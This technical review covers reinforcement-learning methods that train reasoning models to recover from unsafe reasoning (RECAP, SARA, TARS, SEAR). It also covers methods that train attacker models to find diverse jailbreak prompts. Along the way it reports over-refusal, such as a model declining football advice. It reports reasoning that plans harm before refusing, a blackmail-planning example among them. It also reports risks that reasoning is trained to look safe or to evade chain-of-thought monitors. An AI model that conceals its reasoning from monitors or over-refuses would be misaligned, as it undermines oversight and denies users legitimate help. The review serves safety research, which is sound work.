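| StrongREJECT | 57.83 | 96.81 | 99.68 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| StrongREJECT, prefilled | 45.05 | 79.23 | 98.70 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| WildJailbreak | 24.40 | 72.90 | 88.75 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
| Fortress | 60.83 | 68.86 | 86.84 | 67.85 | 80.17 |
| XSTest | 90.40 | 78.00 | 91.87 | 96.80 | 96.80 |

RECAP had little room to improve on plain harmful requests, where the 8-billion-parameter model went from about ten unsafe answers in 313 to one. The large gain on the prefilled version is unsurprising because RECAP trains on almost the same situation, although the test prefills came from a different model.

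The most informative results are on WildJailbreak and Fortress, whose prompts hide harmful requests in adversarial wording and have no prefills. RECAP gained 12 to 18 points on these benchmarks, so learning to recover from supplied reasoning seems to help when the prompt itself misleads the model. Three human annotators confirmed the direction of the result on 250 responses, rating 82.0 percent of DAPO's and 92.8 percent of RECAP's as safe. RECAP also did better against three other types of attack not included in training.

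The gain in helpfulness is less certain. RECAP kept the smaller model about as helpful as it was before training, while DAPO made it refuse more. But the larger model was equally helpful with either method. In a run with yes-or-no safety rewards, the smaller model scored 95.2 percent on XSTest with RECAP and 89.2 percent with DAPO, a gap less than half as large as in the first comparison.

Peng and colleagues also let an attacker tell the model, up to three times, to disregard its reasoning and start again from the unsafe opening. RECAP's models still gave safe answers almost every time, while the DAPO baseline got noticeably worse. A model that had only learned to object once after a suspicious opening would probably have done worse on this test. The timing of the objections also suggests that RECAP's models had learned more than that. On the prefilled test, more than two thirds of the first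 signs of self-correction appeared after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning.

### How much to prefill, and with what

Peng and colleagues then varied the prefills for the 8-billion-parameter model, using 2,000 prompts without mathematics and prefilling only harmful ones.

| Harmful prompts with prefills | Safe, WildJailbreak | Safe, Fortress | Helpful, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2% | 71.3% | 90.4% |
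| 25% | 67.2% | 71.9% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 92.0% |
| 75% | 85.8% | 85.2% | 91.2% |
| 100% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 89.8% |

Peng and colleagues chose to prefill 50 percent of harmful prompts as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness, although 75 percent was safer on both sets of adversarial prompts. Prefilling every harmful prompt did worse than prefilling 75 percent. They attribute this to the policy never practising starting safe reasoning on its own.

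Longer prefills helped up to a point. The share of safe answers on WildJailbreak rose from 73.9 percent with 100-word prefills to 83.7 percent with 500 words, then fell to 80.6 percent with 700. The 700-word prefills gave the safest results on Fortress, but helpfulness on XSTest dropped from 91.2 to 86.8 percent. So 500 words is a reasonable choice, though not clearly the best one.

The source of the prefills mattered most. On WildJailbreak, training with unsafe openings gave 89.5 percent safe answers, training without prefills gave 63.4 percent, and training with safe openings gave 33.9 percent, not far above the untrained model. Peng and colleagues think the policy earned its reward by continuing the safe openings, and so never learned to correct unsafe reasoning. The result also fits the inference about mixed groups, since nearly every rollout after a safe opening is safe and the program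 discards the group. The two explanations are hard to separate because under both, the model learns little from a prompt with a safe opening.

### Another model's mistakes or the policy's own

A prefill from another model may not resemble the policy's own mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) collects unsafe openings from the policy itself. During training, a guard model labels every token of the policy's reasoning. When it labels two tokens in a row as unsafe, the program cuts the reasoning at the first of them and stores the opening. Later rollouts start from the stored openings. The store holds up to 256 openings and drops the oldest first, so its contents keep up with the changing policy.

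Zhang and colleagues compared this with their own reproduction of RECAP. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak.

| Model | DAPO | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.5 | 74.9 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 87.8 | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.8 | 80.2 | 95.1 |

RECAP's advantage over DAPO was about five points on the first two models and disappeared on the third. When Zhang and colleagues started Qwen3-8B from 500 tokens of its own unsafe reasoning, it recovered 43.4 percent of the time after training with DAPO, 40.6 percent with RECAP and 83.0 percent with Self-ReSET. Unlike WildJailbreak, this test favours Self-ReSET because it closely resembles that method's training.

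The reproduction may understate what RECAP can do. Peng and colleagues had not yet released their code, and Zhang and colleagues used yes-or-no rewards. When Peng and colleagues used such rewards, their gain on WildJailbreak fell from about 16 points to 9. They also reported a gain of about ten points on Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative of the model that did not improve in the reproduction. The two groups also used different training prompts, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

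Self-ReSET is poorly suited to a model that already refuses nearly everything, because it can store only the failures that the policy produces. When the store is empty, it goes back to ordinary prompts. RECAP supplies unsafe openings from the first step, whether or not the policy would have written them. Other methods reward the policy for entering unsafe reasoning on its own.

### Safe replies after unsafe reasoning

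RECAP's judges score only the final answer, so a policy could plan the harm in detail, refuse at the end and still receive the full reward. Zhou and colleagues argue that this can lead to unsafe reasoning followed by a safe reply. Anyone who can read the reasoning could find the harmful content in it.

The paper measures the problem in three ways. The safety score is the share of final answers that a guard model judges safe. The safety-aware rate is the share of reasoning traces with at least one sentence that recognises the request as harmful and gives this as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. The deceptive safety alignment rate is the share of outputs in which either the reasoning or the answer is safe, but not both. Here, reasoning counts as safe if it has a safety-aware sentence or if the guard model judges the whole trace safe.

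"Deceptive" is a strong word for this, because the measure detects disagreement between reasoning and answers, not an intention to mislead. A model whose reasoning and answers are both unsafe would also get a perfect rate of zero, so the mismatch rate means little without the other two measures.

Among models without special training, the gap was often large. With unsafe prefills, Gemma4-8B, an open Google model, gave safe answers to 97.4 percent of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 99.4 percent without prefills. But its safety-aware rate fell from 89.1 to 52.1 percent, and its mismatch rate rose from 5.8 to 37.4 percent. GPT-oss-20B had a mismatch rate of only 1.6 percent with prefills.

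Zhou and colleagues examined the models' internal activations to find out why some models reason unsafely and then refuse. Activations for harmful and harmless prompts differed more clearly just before the answer than just before the reasoning. The researchers attribute this to rewards that depend only on the answer. But GPT-oss-20B showed the same pattern and had almost no mismatches between reasoning and answer, so the pattern can't by itself explain them.

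### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Their remedy is SARA, short for Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment. It keeps RECAP's prefills for half of the prompts but changes the reward for harmful ones to

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

The first and last scores come from a guard model and run from 0 to 1. $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the number before the first safety-aware one. If no sentence is safety-aware, $k = N$ and the reasoning scores 0.

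Suppose that four rollouts all end in a perfect refusal. The model recognises the harm in the first sentence of one, halfway through another, and never in the other two. If the guard model gives the first two traces the top score, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. An answer-only reward would give all four the same score, so the group would produce no update. SARA can therefore update the model using some groups in which every answer is safe, although Zhou and colleagues did not test how often this happened.

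The table compares SARA with the SARA paper's version of RECAP on two DeepSeek models. The prefilled tests use StrongREJECT, and the ordinary tests use harmful requests from the SafeChain dataset. Each cell gives RECAP's figure first and SARA's second.

| Model and test | Safety-aware reasoning | Safe answers | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, prefilled | 57.8% / 75.1% | 99.4% / 97.4% | 29.1% / 14.7% |
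| 8B, ordinary | 71.0% / 72.8% | 98.8% / 95.4% | 3.7% / 3.6% |
| 14B, prefilled | 70.9% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 95.9% | 19.5% / 15.3% |
| 14B, ordinary | 75.8% / 80.4% | 96.6% / 95.0% | 4.2% / 5.4% |

SARA produced more safety-aware reasoning than RECAP in all four cases, but fewer safe answers. Its mismatch rate was also worse on the ordinary test with the larger model. The helpfulness results were mixed. On a hard over-refusal test, SARA answered 91 percent of harmless prompts with the smaller model, compared with 67 percent for RECAP, but 97 percent with the larger model, compared with nearly 100 percent for RECAP.

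A simpler reward may be better for some purposes. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded the smaller model only for the overall safety of its reasoning, its mismatch rate on the prefilled test was 15.6 percent, almost as low as SARA's, and its answers were as safe as RECAP's. But the model wrote fewer safety-aware sentences than it did under SARA.

Their version of RECAP was much weaker than the original. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, on 2,000 prompts, with four rollouts per prompt and prefills of little more than 100 tokens. Peng and colleagues had found that 100 words was the least effective prefill length on WildJailbreak. The comparison supports the claim that answer-only rewards can leave unsafe reasoning in place, but it is weaker evidence of how often full RECAP would leave it there.

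In these experiments, training with prefills lowered the safety-aware rate on ordinary requests for both methods and both models. For SARA on the smaller model, the rate was 89.0 percent without prefills and 72.8 percent with them. One possible reason is that prefilled training teaches the policy to recognise harm late, after the unsafe opening has ended.

Other researchers reward reasoning in different ways. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026), which trains models that take images as input, gives unsafe reasoning a reward of −0.4 when the answer is safe. This penalty applies only to the reasoning tokens, and the safe answer keeps its own positive reward. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one score for safe reasoning and another for the reasoning's agreement with the answer.

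All of these rewards depend on judging reasoning correctly, which is difficult. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found reasoning traces harder to judge overall than prompts or final answers. The policy may also learn to write reasoning that only looks safe. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which training pressure on reasoning led models to hide what they were doing. They checked SARA's gain on the prefilled test with two judges not used in training, and it held up. But those judges looked for the same kind of sentence, so the check could not show whether the sentence influenced the answer.

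## Training a model to explore in its reasoning: TARS and SEAR

RECAP takes its unsafe openings from another model, while two methods from Carnegie Mellon University use variety in the policy's own reasoning. TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety, July 2025) prepares a model so that its rollouts differ from one another when reinforcement learning starts. SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning, June 2026) starts with the same prepared model and rewards it separately for unsafe reasoning and for a safe answer.

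### A light warm-up

TARS trains Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to reason before it answers (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*). The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful prompts from three public datasets. For each prompt, the researchers collected four reasoning traces with answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. They then removed examples with empty reasoning, which left about 3,600.

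They did not require the traces to be perfectly safe, because this stage only has to teach the format and some ways of thinking about safety, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen or weaken. They also trained for only three passes over the data, at a low learning rate, because they worried that a model trained too heavily on these examples would become overconfident in its reasoning and explore less afterwards. The warmed-up model wrote long, rambling traces. It refused much less than the original chat model and was slightly safer.

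### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

The reinforcement learning stage used GRPO with 2,000 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. Kim and colleagues trained five versions, varying the share of harmful prompts from 10 to 90 percent. The harmful prompts came from existing datasets and from rainbow teaming, an automated search for prompts that get a particular model to respond harmfully. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, and half were requests that look dangerous but aren't.

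For a harmful prompt, a moderation model scores the answer from 0 to 1 in categories such as violence and hate. If $m$ is the highest of these scores, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m < 0.1 \\ 1 - m & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a harmless prompt, a general reward model scores how well the answer does the task. Either reward drops to zero if the output does not mark its reasoning correctly.

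Kim and colleagues included the 0.1 tolerance to give the model more freedom to explore. The tolerance also keeps normalisation from magnifying trivial differences between refusals. Answers with harm scores of 0.01 and 0.08 both get a reward of 1, while a score of 0.12 gets 0.88. But if all eight answers score below 0.1 and are in the right format, they form a zero-variance group. As the policy gets safer, more of the learning signal must therefore come from harmless prompts, where the graded rewards will nearly always differ.

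### Training on harmful prompts alone

In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts. The reward soon reached its maximum and the responses became much shorter. The model also refused harmless requests. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned that instructions could be risky and declined. In the most extreme case, where the warm-up data still contained empty traces, the model learned to refuse immediately without reasoning.

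The safety reward does not depend on what the reasoning contains, so a refusal earns 1 even with no reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that the model converged on the shortest kind of reasoning in its warm-up data. GRPO's original loss may have contributed, because it gives more weight to tokens in shorter rollouts.

Mixing in harmless prompts brought back longer reasoning on both harmful and harmless prompts. Keeping only harmful prompts and scoring them with the general reward model gave a similar trade-off between safety and helpfulness, but a narrower range of options. In the versions with at least half harmful prompts, adding harmless prompts that look dangerous also reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

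### Does a light warm-up make rollouts more varied?

Kim and colleagues compared three strengths of warm-up. Before reinforcement learning, they sampled eight responses to each harmless training prompt and scored them with the reward model. The last column of the table shows the best score minus the average.

| Warm-up | Average of eight | Best of eight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest (learning rate 0.00001) | 0.893 | 0.947 | 0.054 |
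| TARS (0.00003, three passes) | 0.912 | 0.950 | 0.038 |
| Heavy (0.0001, six passes) | 0.849 | 0.912 | 0.064 |

The TARS setting led to the best trade-off after reinforcement learning. The heavy warm-up came second, ahead of the lightest training. Kim and colleagues attribute the result to diversity, which they measure by the best score among eight responses. But that score also rises when all the responses improve. The difference between the best and average scores is a more direct sign of diversity, and it is smallest for TARS. This may be partly a ceiling effect, since an average of 0.912 leaves little room for a higher best score.

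The measurement also covers only harmless prompts, so it doesn't show whether a lighter warm-up produces a wider range of safe and unsafe responses to harmful prompts. The experiment supports a moderate warm-up, but it is weak evidence that variety is why it works.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with supervised training on fixed reasoning traces, preference training, and reinforcement learning without reasoning. They measured safety on HarmBench under four types of attack and helpfulness on XSTest, and TARS had the best trade-off between the two. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also beat supervised training with reasoning, so the benefit did not come from reasoning alone.

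One of the attacks optimises a suffix so that the model starts writing a harmful answer where its reasoning should be. After this attack, 31 percent of TARS outputs lacked the marker that ends the reasoning, compared with 8 percent for the supervised model. TARS was still safer overall. When the marker was present, 92.8 percent of its outputs were safe, compared with 82.7 percent for the supervised model. When the marker was missing, the figures were 83.8 and 78.9 percent.

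Some of those safe outputs had a complete harmful answer in place of the reasoning, followed by a refusal. The test counted them as safe because it judged only the text after the marker, but anyone who could see the whole output would have received the harmful answer.

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), researchers at IBM and Michigan State University, reached a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning with larger models in *Beyond SFT*. They trained models on the prompts in STAR-1, a small safety dataset. The supervised version imitated the dataset's responses. The reinforcement learning version wrote its own, and a reward model scored the reasoning and answer together. Higher numbers in the table are better. The first two tests measure safety, and AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.

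| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untrained | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% |
| Supervised | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% |
| Supervised | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% |

The gains over supervised training on STAR-1 are modest. Supervised training on other datasets did much worse, and one of them lowered Qwen3-8B's AttaQ score from 0.73 to 0.49. Reinforcement learning may therefore have the advantage of not needing good example responses, though it does need a good reward model. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses, and Jia and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so over-refusal could account for some of the improvement. They also did not test adversarial attacks.

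Jia and colleagues also measured each model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, around words such as "wait" and "but", where reasoning often changes direction. On unsafe prompts, average entropy fell from 0.24 in the original DeepSeek model to 0.12 after supervised training and 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning lowered it only from 3.12 to 3.00. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes the model safer by suppressing unsafe exploration.

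SEAR tries to increase unsafe exploration, but its results don't necessarily conflict with those of Jia and colleagues, who made each model follow text written by the original model and measured its uncertainty. A model can have low uncertainty about its next token and still be writing something harmful.

### Reasoning as a rubber stamp

SEAR began by testing four open models on 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, sorting their reasoning into five levels of harmfulness and checking whether their final answers were safe. The models rarely reasoned unsafely, and when they did, they seldom recovered. The reasoning and the answer were usually either both safe or both unsafe.

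The SEAR paper argues that such reasoning often just justifies a response the model has already chosen. If the model avoids thinking about anything alarming, it may never work out that an odd-sounding request is harmless. The paper therefore proposes that the model consider how it might fulfil the request before deciding how to respond.

An analysis of TARS tentatively suggests that models partly decide in advance. Kim and colleagues projected the models' internal representations of attack prompts and harmless prompts, taken before any reasoning, into two dimensions. Carnegie Mellon University's *TARS* project page reports a margin between the two groups of 2.21 for TARS and 0.88 for reinforcement learning without reasoning. The projection distorts distances, so these numbers are only suggestive, but the model seems to distinguish many of the attack prompts from the harmless ones before it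 writes anything.

### Three ways to reward unsafe reasoning

SEAR trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, it rewards harmful reasoning and a safe answer. The first version combined the two into a single reward for the whole rollout. The answers soon became about as safe as the reward could make them, and from then on harmful reasoning dominated the training.

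When all eight answers in a group earn the full safety score, the only remaining differences are in the reasoning, and normalisation magnifies even small differences. The change in reasoning also used up the policy's KL budget, which covers harmless prompts too, and so made over-refusal worse.

The researchers then kept the single reward but left out rollouts whose answers already had the maximum safety score. This time, the reasoning became less harmful during training instead of more. In the starting model, unsafe reasoning usually leads to an unsafe answer, so the remaining rollouts with the best answers tend to have the least harmful reasoning, and the single reward reinforces both.

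The final version gives reasoning and answers separate rewards. If rollout $i$ scores $h_i$ for harmful reasoning and $s_i$ for the safety of its answer, the advantages are

$$\hat{A}_i^{\text{reasoning}} = \frac{h_i - \bar{h}}{\sigma_h}, \qquad \hat{A}_i^{\text{answer}} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

Reasoning tokens receive the first advantage and answer tokens the second. The table shows the difference for three invented rollouts. The last three columns give each reward minus the group average, before division by the standard deviation.

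| Harmful reasoning | Safe answer | Single reward, all tokens | Separate reward, reasoning | Separate reward, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | +0.23 | −0.13 | +0.37 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.32 | +0.12 | −0.43 |

Training with a single reward discourages everything in the last rollout, including the harmful reasoning that the developers want, while training with separate rewards encourages the reasoning and discourages only the answer. As a result, the policy reaches unsafe reasoning more often and gets more practice at answering safely after it. In training, the reasoning became more harmful, but the increase stayed under control and the answers remained safe.

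SEAR also caps the reward for harmful reasoning at 0.3, so reasoning that scores above that level gets no extra reward. Once every trace in a group reaches the cap, the reasoning rewards are equal and no longer change the policy. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the reasoning and answer advantages on the same scale, so the cap does not make reasoning count for less than the answer.

Another limit is a filter that SEAR kept in its final version, which updates the policy only on rollouts whose answer advantage is not zero. If all eight answers are equally safe, SEAR drops the whole group, even if the reasoning differs. This probably helps restrain harmful reasoning, since the policy can learn it only from prompts where its answers still vary. But it also means that SEAR does not solve the problem of a model that always refuses.

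### SEAR's results

Training with competing rewards can be unstable, so SEAR's developers trained the model four times and averaged the resulting weights. They did the same for the two versions they compared it with, one trained with a reward only for safe answers and the other with a single combined reward.

They measured safety on HarmBench under two types of attack, and compliance on three sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. The first results column combines safety and compliance. The other columns show how safe the answers to requests from the ClearHarm and Fortress test sets were after a prefill of several sentences of harmful reasoning written by another model.

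| Model | Safety and compliance | ClearHarm, prefilled | Fortress, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only, 1.5B | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Single combined reward, 1.5B | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| SEAR, 1.5B | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |
| TARS-7B | 0.909 | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen3-1.7B | not given here | 0.610 | 0.677 |

SEAR scored higher than TARS-7B, which Featherless AI's *Overview of TARS-7B* describes as a version of TARS built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the model trained with the single combined reward matched TARS-7B and achieved nearly half of SEAR's gain over the model trained with the answer-only reward. This is a little surprising, because the developers had blamed the combined reward for worsening over-refusal.

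The combined score is the quadratic mean, $\sqrt{(a^2 + b^2)/2}$, where $a$ is the safety rate and $b$ the compliance rate. This is an odd way to measure balance, because it favours uneven results. A model that is 90 percent safe and 90 percent compliant scores 0.90, and so does one that is perfectly safe but only 79 percent compliant. A model that refuses everything still scores 0.71. A two-point difference could therefore partly reflect how each model divides its errors between the two tests.

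On the prefilled tests, SEAR beat the answer-only reward by 3.2 and 4.6 points, but it beat the single combined reward by only 0.7 and 1.7 points. Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 0.75 and 0.81 on ClearHarm and around 0.65 on Fortress, below all three of the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models. A larger model therefore does not automatically recover better, although the Qwen3 models had not gone through SEAR's safety training.

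The researchers also tried teaching recovery by imitation. They used one model to write harmful openings and another to continue them towards a refusal, then trained on the results. The resulting model had a worse trade-off than SEAR and was notably weaker against attacks, which fits what Kim and Jia and their colleagues found about supervised training.

SEAR has been tested only as a single averaged model with 1.5 billion parameters, so its results do not show how much individual runs vary or whether the method works at a larger scale. The same moderation model provided the safety rewards and judged the prefilled tests. It may recognise hateful or violent language better than calmly worded technical instructions, and a policy trained on its scores could learn to exploit such gaps.

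### Should unsafe thoughts earn a reward?

There are two main reasons to reward them. The first is that the policy practises recovering from its own unsafe reasoning. Self-ReSET's advantage over RECAP gives this idea some support. The better results on prefilled tests also suggest that the practice works, though the gain over simpler rewards is small.

The other argument is that considering the harmful interpretation of a request helps the model tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. The evidence for this is less direct. A language model rated SEAR's reasoning about as relevant to the prompts as TARS's, so SEAR had not just learned to write unrelated toxic text. But relevant thoughts may not influence the answer. SEAR rewards unsafe reasoning only on harmful prompts, so any benefit on harmless ones must come from generalisation. A more direct test would be to remove the unsafe thoughts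 from a trace and check whether the model still makes the same decision.

As with RECAP, though, the reasoning may contain help that the model leaves out of its answer. In one of SEAR's published examples, a model asked about blackmail works through the steps, observes that they are illegal, returns to planning the threats and finally refuses. A company could hide such reasoning from users, but anyone who runs an open model can read it. SARA rewards a model for recognising harm early, which discourages much of the reasoning that SEAR encourages.

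The SEAR paper acknowledges that exploring the most harmful path may not be the best way to reduce over-refusal. SEAR's separate rewards could encourage another kind of exploration, such as considering several possible reasons for a request. This approach might keep some of the benefit while producing less harmful text.

### The cost to monitoring

Developers also read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI gives the example of an AI agent that writes more than 10,000 lines of complex code, too much for a person to practically review by hand. If the agent plans to cheat, this may be easier to spot in its reasoning than in the code. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* argues that the safety of advanced systems increasingly depends on oversight methods such as monitoring.

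A monitor that flags unsafe reasoning is most useful when such reasoning usually leads to unsafe behaviour, and SEAR deliberately weakens that connection. Suppose two models each give 20 unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful requests, always after unsafe reasoning. The first reasons unsafely on 40 of the requests, so half of the monitor's alarms are followed by an unsafe answer. The second has learned to explore and reasons unsafely on 400, so only one alarm in 20 is followed by an unsafe answer.

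For a simple question, the monitor could check the answer instead of the reasoning. An agent's actions can be harder to judge. SEAR's experiments did not involve agents, but if a model trained with SEAR also explored in its reasoning when working as an agent, a monitor might have trouble distinguishing plans the model intends to carry out from those it is only exploring.

Rewarding the reasoning, for whatever quality, also risks making it less useful to monitors. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* notes that researchers are concerned changes in training could have this effect. With SARA, the worry was that the policy might learn to write reasoning that only looks safe. SEAR pushes the reasoning towards more visible harm, so it may be less likely to teach concealment. But it could still fill the reasoning with thoughts that the model writes only because they earn a reward.

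OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning directly, but it discovered that it had accidentally done so while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* states that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. A limited amount of grading may therefore do little damage, but this reassurance does not apply well to SEAR, which grades the reasoning on every harmful prompt in order to change it.

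The harm also depends on how much a developer relies on monitoring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* criticises Anthropic for similar accidents but notes that the company's claims about risk did not depend much on reading its models' reasoning. Rewarding a model's reasoning also doesn't always have to make that reasoning harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats monitorability as a direct target for training.

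A developer who wants to keep reasoning informative could instead use RECAP's prefills, which let the policy practise recovery without rewarding it for writing unsafe thoughts of its own. SEAR's experiments did not include RECAP, so it is unclear whether rewarding unsafe thoughts adds enough safety to justify making the reasoning harder to interpret.

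## Training an attacker to find many different prompts: GFlowNet red-teaming

Most of the methods so far take the prompts as given and look for unsafe outputs or unsafe reasoning. Red-teaming instead searches for prompts on which the model fails more often. People first did this by hand, which is slow and expensive. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, estimates that the crowdworkers who wrote Anthropic's collection of about 39,000 attacks cost $60,000 or more.

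Perez and colleagues automated the search in 2022 by training one language model, the attacker, to write prompts for another, the target. The target answers each prompt, and a judge scores how harmful the answer is. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write the highest-scoring prompts, with a KL penalty to keep them close to natural text. According to the survey, attackers trained this way covered only a limited range of the possible prompts.

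### Why an attacker repeats itself

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) suggest that maximising the score pushes the attacker towards writing the same successful prompts every time, and that nothing in the reward encourages it to look for new ones.

Even without sampling noise, an attacker trained by policy gradient can come to repeat one prompt when another works equally well. Suppose it writes prompt A 2 percent of the time and prompt B 1 percent of the time, both always succeed, and everything else it writes fails. If the attacker's policy is a softmax with a separate score for each outcome, the exact policy gradient raises the score of each successful prompt in proportion to its current probability, so A's score rises faster than B's. By the time the attacker succeeds 99 percent of the time, A makes up 97 percent of its prompts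 and B only 2 percent.

Real attacker models collapse in much the same way. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with PPO against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and had it write 1,024 prompts. About 92 percent succeeded, but when the researchers grouped the successful ones by meaning, they found only three different attacks on average. Training the target to refuse those three might not make it any safer against other attacks.

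### Rewarding novelty and filling a grid

Hong and colleagues added rewards for randomness and novelty. For a prompt $x$ that leads to an answer $y$, the attacker maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)$$

Here $R(y)$ is the harm score, and the next two terms are the KL penalty and an entropy bonus. The novelty terms $B_i$ compare the prompt with all those the attacker has written so far. One measures overlap in short word sequences, and the other measures similarity in meaning using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when texts have similar meanings. A prompt becomes less novel each time the attacker repeats it, so the attacker has a reason to try different ones.

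In one test, the attacker added a few words to the beginning of a film review, and GPT-2 continued the text. The novelty rewards made the attacker's prompts more varied, and the attacker succeeded about as often as one trained without the rewards. Hong and colleagues also got harmful answers from a Llama 2 model that had been trained heavily with human feedback to avoid giving them.

*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) builds variety into the search by keeping a grid of prompts, in which the rows might be categories of harm and the columns styles of attack. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, each step picks a stored prompt and a target cell. A language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell, and a preference model decides whether the new prompt should replace the one already there.

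One run of rainbow teaming can produce hundreds of prompts, but the size of the grid limits their number, and the search needs a lot of computing power. Researchers also have to choose the categories in advance, so the grid has no place for kinds of attack they didn't think of. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, rainbow teaming found 33 different successful attacks, while PPO found three and PPO with novelty rewards found four.

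Researchers at OpenAI took a different approach in 2024, using a language model to propose varied goals for the attacks. They then trained an attacker with reinforcement learning to make several attempts at each goal, rewarding attempts that differed from its earlier ones.

### Sampling prompts in proportion to their reward

Another option is to change the goal of training so that the ideal attacker is varied by definition. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, do this with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. This is a method for training a model to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. Their reward for a prompt $x$ is

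$$R(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\log s(x,y)\right]\right)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $s(x,y)$ is the judge's estimate of the probability that the target's answer $y$ is unsafe. The second factor measures how natural the prompt is, using the probability that the original attacker model gives it. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly each factor separates good prompts from mediocre ones.

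The table compares this with maximisation for an invented attacker that can write only four prompts, all equally natural.

| Prompt | Judge's score | Maximising | Proportional, β = 1 | Proportional, β = 0.1 | Proportional, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 100% | 30% | 47% | 90% |
| B | 0.88 | 0% | 29% | 38% | 10% |
| C | 0.80 | 0% | 27% | 15% | under 0.001% |
| D | 0.42 | 0% | 14% | 0.02% | practically 0% |

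At $\beta = 1$, the average score is 0.80 instead of 0.90, a small loss in exchange for finding four prompts instead of one. At $\beta = 0.01$, the attacker is again close to just maximising the score.

To train the attacker, Lee and colleagues minimise the trajectory balance loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \left(\log Z + \log p_\theta(x) - \log R(x)\right)^2$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the attacker's current probability of writing prompt $x$, and $Z$ is a learned number that should end up equal to the sum of the rewards over all prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only when each prompt's probability is $R(x)/Z$.

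In the example with $\beta = 1$, $Z$ should be 3. If the attacker writes A 60 percent of the time, the expression in brackets is $\log(3 \times 0.6/0.9)$, or +0.69, so the update makes A less likely even though A is the best prompt. If the attacker writes D only 1 percent of the time, the expression is −2.64, so the update pushes D's probability up much more strongly than it pushes A's down.

In theory, ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar solution. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for the ideal attacker under that objective, which also spreads probability over many prompts. The practical difference is that the trajectory balance loss applies to any prompt, however it was obtained, so it does not need the importance weights that a policy gradient requires for high-temperature samples.

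Lee and colleagues draw about half of their training prompts from a store of earlier ones, so successful prompts stay in use after the attacker has stopped writing them. The attacker writes the rest, sometimes at a sampling temperature of 1 and sometimes at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2.

### When the target refuses almost everything

The GFlowNet attacker did well against GPT-2 and Dolly, which have no safety fine-tuning. But only 11.6 percent of its prompts succeeded against Gemma-2b-it, which has been safety fine-tuned. Showing GPT-2 five example attacks and asking it for another worked better against Gemma, with 18.3 percent of those prompts succeeding.

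Lee and colleagues suspect that the reward becomes too sparse. When the target refuses nearly everything, most prompts get a harm score close to zero, so the attacker learns little about where to explore.

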